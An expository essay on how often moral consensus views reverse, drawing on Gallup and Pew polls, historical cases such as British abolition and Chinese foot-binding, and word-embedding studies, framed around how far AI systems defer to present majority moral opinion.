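# How often moral consensus reverses, and how far AI should defer to present moral agreement

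## What counts as a moral consensus and as its reversal

A moral consensus is wide agreement within a society about what is right, permissible or wrong. Some agreement is so wide that people hardly notice it as a moral position. In the United States, 96% of adults say that eating meat is morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and 91% say the same about contraception, according to Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026). Other views once had similar support and lost it. Pleasants (2018), in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, recalls that many people's parents and grandparents thought a person's skin colour, gender or sexuality justified treatment that most people now consider cruel and unjust.

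The difference between moral views that last and those that don't now matters in practice to AI designers, who have to decide how a model should respond when a user asks whether something is wrong, or when a task depends on the answer. Pollsters can measure present majority opinion, and following it keeps the designer's own morals out of the product. But a model that followed the American majority in 1958 would have disapproved of marriages between Black and white people, which only 4% of Americans approved of at the time, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that most work on aligning AI with a community's moral preferences neglects how those preferences change. That study trained models on its participants' moral choices, and the models' error rates rose over time for participants with unstable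 preferences. Changes over decades should cause considerably more trouble than those within a single study.

Deference means giving other people's agreement weight in what one believes, says or does, beyond the weight of their arguments. In the case of the 96% on meat, a model defers in belief if the near-unanimity raises the probability it assigns to meat-eating being permissible. It defers in speech if it answers questions on the subject in line with the majority, or treats the majority view as the default. It defers in action if it orders beef for a user's dinner party without raising the moral question. One kind of deference can occur without the others. A vegetarian waiter, for example, can serve steak without changing his mind about eating meat.

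### How much agreement, and whose

For counting purposes, a view is a moral consensus if at least 70% of a representative sample hold it or, for the time before polls, if law, teaching and nearly all recorded opinion upheld it. The 70% is a convention, as there is no standard threshold. In *Toward an Operational Definition of Consensus*, the political scientist Holsti (1993) found that other writers had used 90%, 75%, two-thirds, "somewhere between 60 percent and 75 percent" and a bare majority. He thought that a bare majority made the word redundant and that requiring unanimity made it useless for surveys, and he set the threshold for the strongest consensus at 75%. Medical researchers also have to choose a threshold in Delphi studies, where a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds in search of agreement. Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 of these studies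 in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* and found that the usual cut-offs were 70%, 75% or 80%, which makes 70% an ordinary choice, if a little lenient.

The threshold for calling something a consensus greatly affects how many countries have one. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports surveys in 25 countries that asked whether it is morally unacceptable for married people to have an affair. With a 60% threshold, there is a consensus against affairs in 23 of the 25 countries. With a 70% threshold there is one in 16, and with an 80% threshold in only 9.

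Sampling error also makes it harder to tell whether a consensus exists. Gallup asks roughly 750 people about each behaviour in its yearly survey of moral attitudes, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The share calling gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable was 71% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, according to Gallup (2026). It is safer to conclude that the 2022 figure never established a consensus than that a consensus existed and disappeared within a year. A count of consensus views should therefore require more than a single poll just above the threshold.

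Whether there is a consensus also depends on whose agreement counts. In Mexico, 56% of adults call using marijuana morally wrong, so the country has no consensus on it. Pew Research Center found that the figure is 70% among Mexicans without a secondary education, which is a consensus within that group, but 39% among those with one. A survey of only an educated elite would therefore misrepresent the country. Holsti makes a related point about political parties. If two equal-sized parties each favour something by 67%, total support is 67%. Total support is about the same if one party favours it unanimously and only a third of the other does, but we wouldn't expect the two agreements to be equally secure.

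A world consensus is harder to define than a national one. Across the 25 countries, the median share of adults who condemn affairs is 77%, but the median gives every country equal weight, so Sweden counts as much as India. On some questions there is no world consensus, because national ones conflict. In Nigeria, 96% of adults say homosexuality is morally wrong, as do 93% in Indonesia, compared with 5% in Germany and Sweden. A model with users in both Lagos and Stockholm cannot defer to a single consensus on this question. Its designer first has to choose which population's consensus it will follow, and that is already a moral choice of sorts.

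### Reversal, erosion and the time allowed

A reversal happens when the majority moves from one side of a moral question to the other. It is complete when the new view is itself a consensus. American opinion on interracial marriage is the standard example. Approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968, went from 48% to 64% between two polls in the 1990s, and reached 94% in 2021. If a consensus requires 60% approval, the reversal was complete in 1997, when Gallup first found a majority in favour. If it requires 70%, the reversal was complete in 2003, and if 80%, in 2011.

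Whether a consensus counts as reversed also depends on how much time one allows. Thirty years after the 1958 poll, approval was still short of a majority. After forty years, a majority approved. After fifty, the reversal was complete by the 70% standard but not by the 80% one. A claim that moral consensus "rarely" or "often" reverses therefore means little without a number of years.

Erosion, the milder event, occurs when a consensus loses ten or more points of support but keeps its majority. Moral acceptance of the death penalty in the United States peaked at 71% in 2006, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New poll shows more Americans view the death penalty as morally unacceptable* (2026), and stood at 52% in the 2026 survey described in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage also eroded, from 70% in 2022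 to 58% in 2026. Acceptance of birth control fell from 92% to 83% over the same four years, one point short of the threshold, as Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports. Given the margins of error, the difference between these last two declines deserves little weight.

Even a large swing in opinion can fail to count as the reversal of a consensus. In Kenya, the share of adults calling divorce morally wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, the biggest change on divorce that Pew Research Center found anywhere. The majority view reversed, but 59% was too low to be a consensus under even the most lenient of the three thresholds.

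### Base rates, log odds and calibration

The reference class is a defined set of past consensus views. The base rate of reversal is the share of those views that reversed within a stated number of years. Suppose polls in 1980 had found forty moral views above the 70% line, and the majority had changed sides on six of them by 2020. The base rate would be 15% over forty years.

The rate of reversal is easy to calculate once a set of cases has been chosen, but choosing the set is hard. People think first of cases such as the abolition of slavery because opinion changed, and a list of famous reversals would give a useless base rate of 100%. Survey questions have a weaker form of the same bias, because pollsters mostly ask about matters that somebody disputes. They don't ask every year whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour's well, for example, so there tends to be no data over time on the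 most stable agreements.

Log odds are a better unit than percentage points for comparing the speed of change across issues. A rise in support from 4% to 20% and a rise from 48% to 64% are both gains of sixteen points, but the first multiplies the number of adherents by five, often against heavy social pressure, while the second adds a third. The odds of a view are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who don't, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Support of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1 and log odds of 1.39, support of 50% gives even odds and log odds of 0, and support of 20% gives log odds of −1.39. Approval of interracial marriage rose from 4% to 20%, a move of 1.79 in log odds, and later from 48% to 64%, a move of 0.66.

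The log-odds scale also shows why the base rate of reversal depends so heavily on the threshold for consensus. Views with 60%, 70% and 80% support have log odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. Suppose opinion moves against all three at a steady 0.05 a year, about half the average pace of the change on interracial marriage. The first view loses its majority in 8 years, the second in 17 and the third in 28. A researcher who sets a low threshold will therefore include many views that are already close to losing their majority, and will report that consensus is fragile. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), which estimates change on 33 moral issues with data from 94 societies, avoids a threshold by treating a norm as the average opinion in a society. That definition suits the study of direction and speed, but not the designer's question, which is about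 majorities changing sides.

A forecaster is calibrated when the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred present consensus views a 10% chance of reversing within fifty years, about ten of them will reverse in that time.

### Losing support and being wrong

Reversal is different from moral error, which means that a view is mistaken. A majority can abandon a correct view or hold a mistaken one for centuries. Majorities in different countries hold opposing views on homosexuality, so unless moral truth varies from country to country, at least one of those views is mistaken now, and it would still be mistaken if it never lost an adherent. A 15% base rate of reversal would therefore not mean a 15% chance that a given consensus view is wrong. Inferring one from the other would require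 a further argument about why opinion changes.

Philosophers who write about "moral revolutions" also mostly separate whether moral beliefs changed from whether the change was right. In *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (2020), John Danaher uses the term for a change in social beliefs and practices, and sets aside any change in moral truth, "if such a thing exists". In *The Study of Moral Revolutions as Naturalized Moral Epistemology* (2019), Lowe says that a moral revolution occurs when a substantial majority of a society or subculture comes to accept a general moral belief that a substantial majority had rejected. This definition leaves open whether the change is for the better. Lowe notes that people on the left and right can agree that the sexual revolution happened while arguing about whether it was a good thing.

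A moral revolution, as Lowe defines it, is close to a complete reversal. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) surveys other accounts, which add further conditions, most commonly that the change be deep. Robert Baker holds that a revolution replaces one moral framework with an incompatible one, so that the old practice becomes unthinkable, and that dissidents must have set out to bring this about. He calls change that nobody campaigned for "drift" and change within the existing framework "reform". Cecilie Eriksen also requires radical change but allows it to be unintended. Kwame Anthony Appiah calls a revolution "a large change in a small time", but Nigel Pleasants thinks revolutions are often slow. Pleasants also ties the concept to progress, whereas Baker counts the medical ethics of Nazi Germany as a revolution for the worse.

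A change in majority opinion doesn't have to meet these extra conditions to count as a reversal. Kenyan opinion on divorce may have drifted without dissidents or a new framework, and it would still count. This definition is shallower, but two people with the same polls can agree on whether it applies, which is necessary for estimating a base rate. The philosophers' cases would also make a poor reference class. Klenk and colleagues suspect selection bias in the examples, most of which are changes the philosophers seem to approve of.

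### Belief, law and practice

Accounts of moral revolution also differ over what has to change. Appiah requires a change in both behaviour and attitude. Lowe defines it by a change in belief, because a dictator could impose a sweeping policy change on people whose morals had not changed. The definitions of consensus and reversal above also concern belief, not law or practice, which can change decades earlier.

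Capital punishment in Britain shows that a moral consensus can outlast a change in the law by decades. The last execution took place in 1964, and the death penalty for murder ended the following year. Yet in 1986, when the British Social Attitudes survey first asked, 74% of the public agreed that death was the most appropriate sentence for some crimes, according to The Conversation's *Support for the death penalty drops to lowest recorded level in Britain*. Support first fell below half in 2014, at 48%. Only 35% disagreed that year and the rest took neither side, so the consensus had not reversed. In a later poll with a different question, YouGov found 50% in favour of bringing the death penalty back for some crimes and 45% against.

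This matters most for the centuries before polls, when statutes are often the best record. Klenk and colleagues suggest that scholars might trace moral revolutions through the judicial record, if law and morals move together. A historian who had only British statutes would date the end of the consensus for hanging to 1965 and be wrong by more than twenty years.

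## Historical cases from before opinion polls

Pollsters only began to survey representative samples of the public in the 1930s. Before then, historians have to infer what most people thought from statutes, sermons, petitions, court records and books, nearly all of which came from a minority. British slavery is a good test of how much this kind of evidence can support, because it has some of the richest records and the longest-running debate about causes.

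### British slavery and the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried more than half of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, and in 1805 Britain's West Indian colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar, according to *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023). *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) says that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade saw it as an unalterable fact. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes slavery as the norm for most of human history. He knows of no movement against slavery as such before the eighteenth century, though people had objected to particular practices. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the peoples it had conquered in the Americas.

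It's less clear that this acceptance of slavery was a moral consensus. According to Brown's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, unease about slavery was common long before anyone campaigned against it. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which would have been pointless unless both sides saw something wrong with it. Many people who learned the details of the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. Brown compares them to people today who think killing animals for food is cruel but eat meat anyway. Law and nearly all recorded opinion therefore upheld the view that slavery was tolerable, which is weaker than the view that it was right.

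The recorded opinions also came from free people. Most inhabitants of the sugar colonies were enslaved, and a poll of everyone in Jamaica in 1750 would hardly have found 70% in favour of slavery. But someone could hate being a slave without objecting to slavery. Brown tells 80,000 Hours about West African princes who traded slaves and were then captured and shipped to the Americas themselves. They eventually got home by way of England and went straight back to trading slaves.

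The first organised opponents of slavery were Quakers, members of a small Protestant denomination without a priesthood. In the 1760s and 1770s, Quakers in the American colonies came to treat slaveholding as incompatible with membership. British Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, without success. In 1787 twelve people, nine of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the trade, and within a year 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, had signed a petition. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Slavery continued, though many campaigners had expected it to die out once the supply of captives stopped, and from 1823 they campaigned against it directly. An Act of 1833 turned enslaved people in the West Indies into apprentices, and full freedom followed in 1838, 51 years after the society's founding. Jones (1998), in *Popular abolitionism in national and regional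 politics, 1787-1838*, calls abolitionism the first modern social movement.

It is hard to say how many Britons had changed their minds by then. Parliament received at least 12,000 petitions, and a fifth of the public signed one in 1833. Figueroa and Fouka describe that fifth as men over 15 in one passage and as all adults in another, which would be roughly twice as many people. Neither figure shows what the other four-fifths thought. Brown believes no issue united the British public more. He adds that people gave up very little by signing, since almost all the consequences were overseas.

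### Was abolition likely?

If abolition was bound to happen, slavery is evidence that this kind of consensus gives way in time, but if abolition was a fluke, the same consensus could easily have lasted until today. Historians have given incompatible explanations for Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade. The AHA's *New Perspectives on British Abolition* (2012) lists humanitarian altruism, a cynical manoeuvre by capitalists, fear after the revolution in Haiti, and middle-class Protestantism.

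The strongest case that abolition was inevitable used to be economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up its slave system because industry had outgrown it and the sugar colonies were losing their value. Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interest. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in the *New York Review of Books* concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis but should have separated the colonies' profitability from their structural weaknesses.

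The costs of abolition support Drescher's argument. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 5% of GDP. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the whole effort, including naval patrols and higher sugar prices, cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Brown also knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

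Refuting Williams doesn't show that abolition was an accident, because public pressure for it might have been bound to arise. Brown argues that abolition was contingent because of how the movement began. The American Revolution made slavery a political weapon, and the loss of the American colonies removed many slaveholders from the empire. Without that break, he thinks, it would have been too dangerous for the British government to try to regulate slavery. The Quakers who began the campaign were also unusual in having no hierarchy that could silence dissenters. But whether Quakers turned against slavery also depended on local conditions. Those in Pennsylvania, where slavery existed but the economy didn't depend on it, did so, while those in Barbados never became significant abolitionists.

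Luck also played a part in the later abolition laws. The 1807 ban on the slave trade came from a ministry that lasted about a year, and the 1833 Act abolishing slavery came from a Parliament that had just been reformed for other reasons.

Brown's estimates of the odds don't quite agree. He tells 80,000 Hours that the changes were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says that they weren't inevitable and that he isn't calling them unlikely. Part of the difference probably comes from the starting point. In the podcast he says that the most improbable step was for a movement to appear at all, and that legislation became far more likely once one existed.

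The philosopher William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he argues that widespread legal slavery could have survived to the present. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the peculiar historical moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. He also says that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery wasn't inevitable. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral persuasion and leaves out revolution, war and the compensation paid to slave owners. This matters when abolition is used as evidence about belief, because a slaveholder who takes compensation hasn't necessarily changed his mind.

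Figueroa and Fouka's study makes the movement's growth look less accidental. They matched the petitions to 9,134 parishes and tested whether industrialising parishes petitioned more. Because such parishes might have differed in other ways, Figueroa and Fouka predicted industrial growth from coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills, which long predated the campaign. Parishes with these advantages sent more petitions as industry grew. Manufacturers were the largest group of signatories with known occupations on a surviving Manchester petition of 1806, and they signed earlier than merchants or attorneys.

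Manufacturers had little to lose financially from abolition. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to West Indian plantations, compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests. But money doesn't explain all of the voting. Just 7% of titled MPs had such links, yet they tended to be less favourable to abolition than the merchants, though the difference from other MPs was not statistically significant. Manufacturers also used more language of harm and fairness in their speeches, even on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industrialisation gave power to people who already disliked slavery and could afford to oppose it.

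That is a good reason to expect support for an existing campaign to grow in an industrialising country, but it is much weaker evidence that somebody would have started one. Brown rejects the idea that wealth generally improves values, but says he would look to the rising middle classes for an economic explanation. The two accounts are fairly compatible if luck explains the campaign's start but not its later success.

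According to Brown, no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. The French, Dutch and Portuguese abolitions all followed British pressure, so they should count for much less than three more independent cases. He also thinks the campaign against slavery made a women's rights movement more likely, so even reversals on different subjects can share a cause.

### Foot-binding, torture, duelling, sterilisation and Prohibition

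Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years, then abandoned the custom in less than a hundred. Bound feet made a daughter marriageable, so a family that stopped alone put her prospects at risk. A ban in 1664 lasted only four years. When the American sociologist Sidney Gamble surveyed Ding county in northern China in 1929, he found that 99% of the women born before 1890 had bound feet. Missionaries and converts founded the first society against the practice in Xiamen in 1874. Members of later societies pledged to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to let their sons marry women with natural feet, so that stopping no longer put a daughter's prospects at risk. The Qing court advised against binding in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912. By about 1919, families in Ding county had almost entirely stopped.

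Judicial torture, which courts ordered as part of criminal investigations, was normal in much of continental Europe from the thirteenth century because the rules of evidence for serious crimes demanded either two eyewitnesses or a confession. Its critics included the Jesuit Friedrich Spee in 1631 and the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria in 1764, but there was no mass movement against it. Rulers abolished it in Prussia by 1754, in Austria in 1776, and in France in two steps in 1780 and 1788. The legal historian John Langbein argues in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977) that the moral critics get too much credit, because courts had already found ways to punish suspects on weaker evidence and so had less need for confessions. If he is right, the dates of abolition partly reflect a change in legal procedure.

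British duelling is a doubtful example of an overturned consensus, because it was the code of one class. Gentlemen and officers treated duelling as a duty of honour, and the Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while prime minister. But churchmen condemned the practice, and killing a man in a duel was always murder in law, though juries tolerated it. Opponents formed an association against duelling in the early 1840s, the army changed its rules in 1844 to encourage apologies instead, and the last fatal duel between Englishmen on English soil took place in 1845.

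In the United States, Indiana passed the first law for compulsory eugenic sterilisation in 1907. About thirty states followed, and surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people whom officials judged unfit to have children. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in 1927. In a 1937 *Fortune* magazine poll, about 66% of respondents favoured sterilising "mental defectives", short of the 70% needed for a consensus. The Catholic Church was the main organised opponent, and Pope Pius XI condemned the practice in 1930. States mostly repealed their laws in the 1960s and 1970s, and Virginia did so in 1974.

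Prohibition, the national ban on making and selling alcohol, is hard to reconcile with the view that moral change runs in one direction. Temperance campaigners organised nationally in 1826 and won a constitutional amendment in 1919, which 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified. An association to fight the amendment had already formed in 1918. Repeal came in 1933, after voters chose delegates to state conventions on the question, with about 73% of voters favouring repeal. Legislators had adopted the ban without a national popular vote, so it's unclear whether a consensus against alcohol sales ever existed. Prohibition may show only that an organised minority can get a law passed and that the law can be repealed within fourteen years.

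| Practice | Evidence of wide acceptance | First organised opposition | Legal change | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | Legal; no earlier movement against it | 1787 | 1807 | 20 |
| Slavery in British colonies | Legal; no earlier movement against it | 1787 | 1833, full freedom 1838 | 46–51 |
| Foot-binding in China | 99% of older women in one county | 1874 | 1902 edict, 1912 ban | 28–38 |
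| Judicial torture in France | Ordinary criminal procedure | None; Beccaria's book, 1764 | 1780 and 1788 | 16–24 from the book |
| Duelling in Britain | Code of gentlemen and officers, against the law | Early 1840s | 1844 army rules | About 2 |
| Eugenic sterilisation in Virginia | 8–1 court ruling; 66% in a national poll | Catholic Church, 1930 | 1974 | 44 |
| Sale of alcohol in the US | Long legal in most places | 1826 | 1919 | 93 |
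| Prohibition in the US | Ratification by 46 of 48 states | 1918 | 1933 | 15 |

The gaps in the last column run from about two years to 93, but they don't measure how long opinion took to change. The association against duelling came after centuries of sermons on the subject, while the first Quaker petition against the slave trade came near the start of the argument. Not all the rows concern a consensus, either. Foot-binding qualifies fairly clearly, at least in places like Ding county, and torture and slavery qualify judging by the law. Duelling doesn't qualify, sterilisation falls just short in the one available poll, and Prohibition is uncertain.

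### The missing denominator

A base rate of reversals requires both the number of reversals and the number of consensus views that people held over the same period, and nobody has a list of those views. Historians and philosophers mostly start from the changes, as Pleasants does. This is a sensible way to study how moral change works, but it can't show how unusual such change is.

People also tend to remember the campaigns that won. Britain's Vegetarian Society dates from 1847, sixty years after the society against the slave trade, and the consensus that eating meat is permissible has survived nearly 180 years of organised opposition. Few histories of moral change discuss that opposition at length. The failed foot-binding ban of 1664 and the French abolition of slavery in 1794, which Napoleon reversed eight years later, are also little known. A list of famous cases therefore omits views that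 nobody challenged and campaigns that failed.

Some norms seem to turn up nearly everywhere. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, sharing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 judgements, and 961 of them treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people who stole openly were admired because it showed they weren't afraid. Each society came from a different culture area, which makes it less likely that neighbours had copied one another.

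This is good evidence that norms of cooperation recur, and it suggests that the full list of consensus views would contain many durable ones. But it isn't evidence that a norm lasted in any particular place. Establishing that takes at least two observations of the same society, and most of the accounts cover only a short period, often a single ethnographer's visit. A society that admired obedience to elders in 1920 might have stopped doing so by 1970, and it would still count as a case in favour in the study.

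Most parts of the world accepted slavery in 1700, but within two centuries that acceptance was no longer the norm. Someone surveying the world's societies in 1700 could naturally have concluded that accepting slavery was built into human life. A norm's recurrence across societies is therefore only some reason to expect it to last, though the reason is stronger if cooperation would break down without the norm.

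The way a norm is described also affects how durable it looks. Respect for property is among the seven norms, and it survived the abolition of slavery. British slaveholders appealed to it, and Parliament honoured it by paying them for the people it freed. People changed their view of whether a person could be property. A researcher studying Britain will therefore record centuries of stability if they list the norm as "respect what belongs to others", but a reversal if they list it as "a person may own another person".

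Old legal codes give more direct evidence of persistence. The laws of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC, punish theft and false accusation, and so do the laws of present-day Iraq, which covers much of the same territory. Even there, the record has long gaps.

### Measuring moral sentiment in old books

One way to avoid the bias of memory is to have a computer analyze all the surviving texts. Researchers use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers giving its position in a space with many dimensions. An algorithm places words that appear in similar contexts, such as "fork" and "knife", close together. If researchers build a separate space for each decade's books and align the spaces, they can track how a word's position changes over time.

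Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, did this for English books from 1800 to 1999. They took lists of words that clearly express virtue or vice and calculated the average position of each list. The probability that a word belongs to a class *c* then depends on its distance from that class's average:

p(c | q) ∝ exp(−‖q − m_c‖)

Here q is the position of the word in question and m_c is the average position of the class. If "slavery" lies 1.0 from the average for virtue and 0.8 from the average for vice, the model gives a 55% probability of vice. The researchers tested the model by holding back one word from the lists at a time and having the model classify it. For the 1990s, the model sorted virtue from vice correctly 90% of the time.

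In the early nineteenth century, "slavery" lay near the border between virtue and vice. It then drifted towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved towards virtue. Xie and colleagues explain that writers under monarchies associated democracy with subversion, but their own list of fast-changing words puts the early "democracy" under respect for authority, which counts as a virtue. Their explanation is therefore less believable than the direction of the trend.

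They also ran the method on the 10,000 most frequent nouns, which is closer to a proper denominator because they chose the words by frequency rather than fame. The results are mixed. "Propaganda" moved towards vice, as expected, but so did "cheerfulness" and "candour". We have no independent measure of nineteenth-century opinion to check such results against, and a word can also change its meaning. "Gay" acquired its moral associations after it came to refer to homosexuality, so its path is little evidence of what people in 1850 thought of homosexuality.

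*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) examined how writers used 84 words for relatives, allies, marginalised people, outsiders, animals and the natural world. It measured how much closer each word lay to words of concern, such as "care" and "sympathy", than to words of indifference, such as "neglect". Concern rose from the 1830s to the 1990s, and the rise remained after the study allowed for a general increase in positive language. Concern rose faster for marginalised people than for relatives and allies. But the trends were modest, and the differences between groups were usually larger than the changes over time.

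A newer method is meant to stay closer to what people think of when they hear a word. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, uses experiments in which people say what a word brings to mind. The researchers trained a neural network to predict those moral associations from text, then applied it to more than 20,000 concepts in American writing from the 1850s to the 2000s. Over that time, for example, diseases gained moral associations while supernatural beings lost them. The model's scores correlate at about 0.67 with the associations of people tested between 2011 and 2018, so they account for a little under half of the variation. Nobody ran association experiments in the 1850s, so the accuracy of the earlier scores is unknown.

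All these methods measure which words appear near each other in print, not how many people hold a view. "Slavery" would appear near "cruelty" in both an abolitionist pamphlet and a planter's reply denying the charge. A corpus also counts words instead of people, so a prolific clergyman weighs more than a thousand farm labourers who never published. Xie's and Leach's teams both used the Google Books collection, which holds about 6% of all published books and overrepresents scientific works. The scientific works are a smaller worry because Leach's team found similar trends in fiction and in a balanced collection of American texts. Ramezani and colleagues acknowledge that editorial policy and genre shape what survives in print, and that their results reflect English speakers in the United States.

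The gap in the evidence is especially wide for slavery. Brown notes that even the European traders on the West African coast left few traces, and that the experience of enslaved people is harder still to recover. Books from 1800 can show that published writers were becoming more hostile to slavery, but not what share of the population was already hostile to it.

### Spans without a rate

These cases show that a practice upheld by law and custom for centuries can become indefensible within a lifetime or two. British slavery did so after about fifty years of campaigning, and foot-binding after about forty. The timing of the same reversal can also vary widely from place to place. Mauritania abolished slavery only in 1980, 193 years after the London society was founded.

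These spans come only from views that did reverse, so they are too short as a guide to views in general. The consensus on meat has no end date, so it is left out of any average, along with every other case where the challenge is still going on or has failed. Reversals in the table took about forty years, but concluding that any opposed consensus will be gone in forty years would be like estimating life expectancy only from patients who had already died.

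The rate of reversal is even harder to estimate. Suppose that six consensus views reversed in a group of countries over 250 years. The base rate would be 30% if those countries held twenty such views at the start, but only 1% if they held 600. Historians can't choose between these rates, because the number of views depends on how many uncontroversial norms they write down and how finely they divide them. An estimate requires a list of views that somebody drew up before knowing which would last. Repeated surveys provide one, with the drawback that pollsters chose the questions.

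## How often majorities have changed sides in repeated surveys

Every May since 2001, Gallup has read Americans a list of behaviours and asked whether each is morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal. Gallup chose the behaviours without knowing how opinion on them would develop, so the list can supply the denominator that historians lack for calculating how often majorities change sides. But by 2003 the list had only sixteen items, most of them about sex, marriage, medicine or killing, and none about theft or cruelty to children.

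### A base rate from Gallup's list

Gallup publishes the percentages but doesn't count reversals, so the count below is a new calculation. Each view's starting point is its average support in the 2001 to 2003 polls, which Moore's *Public to Bennett* (2003) lists in full. Averaging reduces the sampling error, but Gallup asked about polygamy and gambling only in 2003. The 2026 figure for suicide comes from The Independent's *America grows more socially conservative* (2026), and the one for medical testing on animals comes from the news site Zeale (2026). The rest come from Gallup's own tables.

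At the start, at least 70% of Americans agreed that polygamy, extramarital affairs, human cloning and suicide were wrong. Five more views had at least 60% support.

| Behaviour | Majority view at the start | Support 2001–2003 | Support May 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygamy | Wrong | 92% | 77% | Eroded |
| Extramarital affairs | Wrong | 90% | 89% | Held |
| Cloning humans | Wrong | 89% | 86% | Held |
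| Suicide | Wrong | 81% | 70% | Eroded |
| Cloning animals | Wrong | 66% | 64% | Held |
| Death penalty | Acceptable | 64% | 52% | Eroded |
| Medical testing on animals | Acceptable | 64% | 45% | Lost its majority |
| Divorce | Acceptable | 63% | 74% | Held |
| Gambling | Acceptable | 63% | 57% | Held |

None of the four views above the 70% line reversed. Two, on suicide and polygamy, eroded, but only narrowly. The view that suicide is wrong would count as having held if the baseline were the 2001 poll alone, when 78% called it wrong, because the loss would then be eight points. For polygamy, Gallup changed the question in 2011 from a husband with more than one wife to a married person with more than one spouse. The share calling it wrong fell four points between the 2010 and 2011 polls (Gallup, 2023). Excluding that drop, the loss is eleven points, which still counts as erosion.

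None of the nine views held by more than 60% of respondents reversed either. Medical testing on animals came closest, with 45% now calling it acceptable and 48% calling it wrong. Neither side has a majority, and the gap is well within the margin of error.

Zero reversals out of four doesn't mean that the base rate is zero. Suppose every consensus view has the same chance p of reversing over the period, and that the views change independently of each other. The chance that none of n views reverses is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

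p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four views the bound is 53%, meaning that even if 53% of consensus views reversed within 25 years, all four would survive about one time in twenty. Birth control could count as a fifth view, since 89% of Americans called it acceptable when Gallup first asked in 2012 and 83% do now. Including it lowers the bound to 45%, although opinion on it has had only fourteen years to reverse. For the nine views above 60% the bound is 28%. If medical testing on animals counted as a reversal, the rate would be one in nine and the bound about 43%.

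Getting the bound below 10% would take 29 views with no reversals. Even these bounds are too tight, because the views aren't independent. For example, a decline in religious belief could weaken opposition to both suicide and polygamy, and four views would then provide less information than four independent trials.

Among the sixteen items, the majority has clearly changed sides only on gay and lesbian relations. An average of 53% of Americans called these relations wrong in 2001–2003, and 62% now call them acceptable. The earlier majority was narrow, which fits the idea that views with narrow support are the ones that flip, but one case is weak evidence.

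A 25-year window is also short compared with the time big reversals take. Surveys on interracial marriage from 1958 to 1983 would not have shown a reversal, because in 1983 50% still disapproved and only 43% approved, although disapproval later almost disappeared.

### Interracial marriage and same-sex marriage

Gallup's series on interracial marriage began in 1958 with 4% approval, but that figure may describe only white adults, because Gallup lists the same 1958 figures for white adults as for the whole country and none for Black adults. In 1968, 56% of Black adults approved, compared with only 17% of white adults. The Supreme Court had struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, so the law changed well before national opinion did.

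Disapproval of interracial marriage in the United States fell from 73% in 1968 to 60% in 1972 and 54% in 1978. Neither side had a majority in the polls of 1983, 1991 and 1994. By 1997 a majority approved, including 61% of white adults, and national disapproval fell from 27% that year to 4% in 2021. Approval barely moved between 1997 and 2002, then rose eight points in about a year and a half. The polls are too noisy to show whether opinion really moved in such steps.

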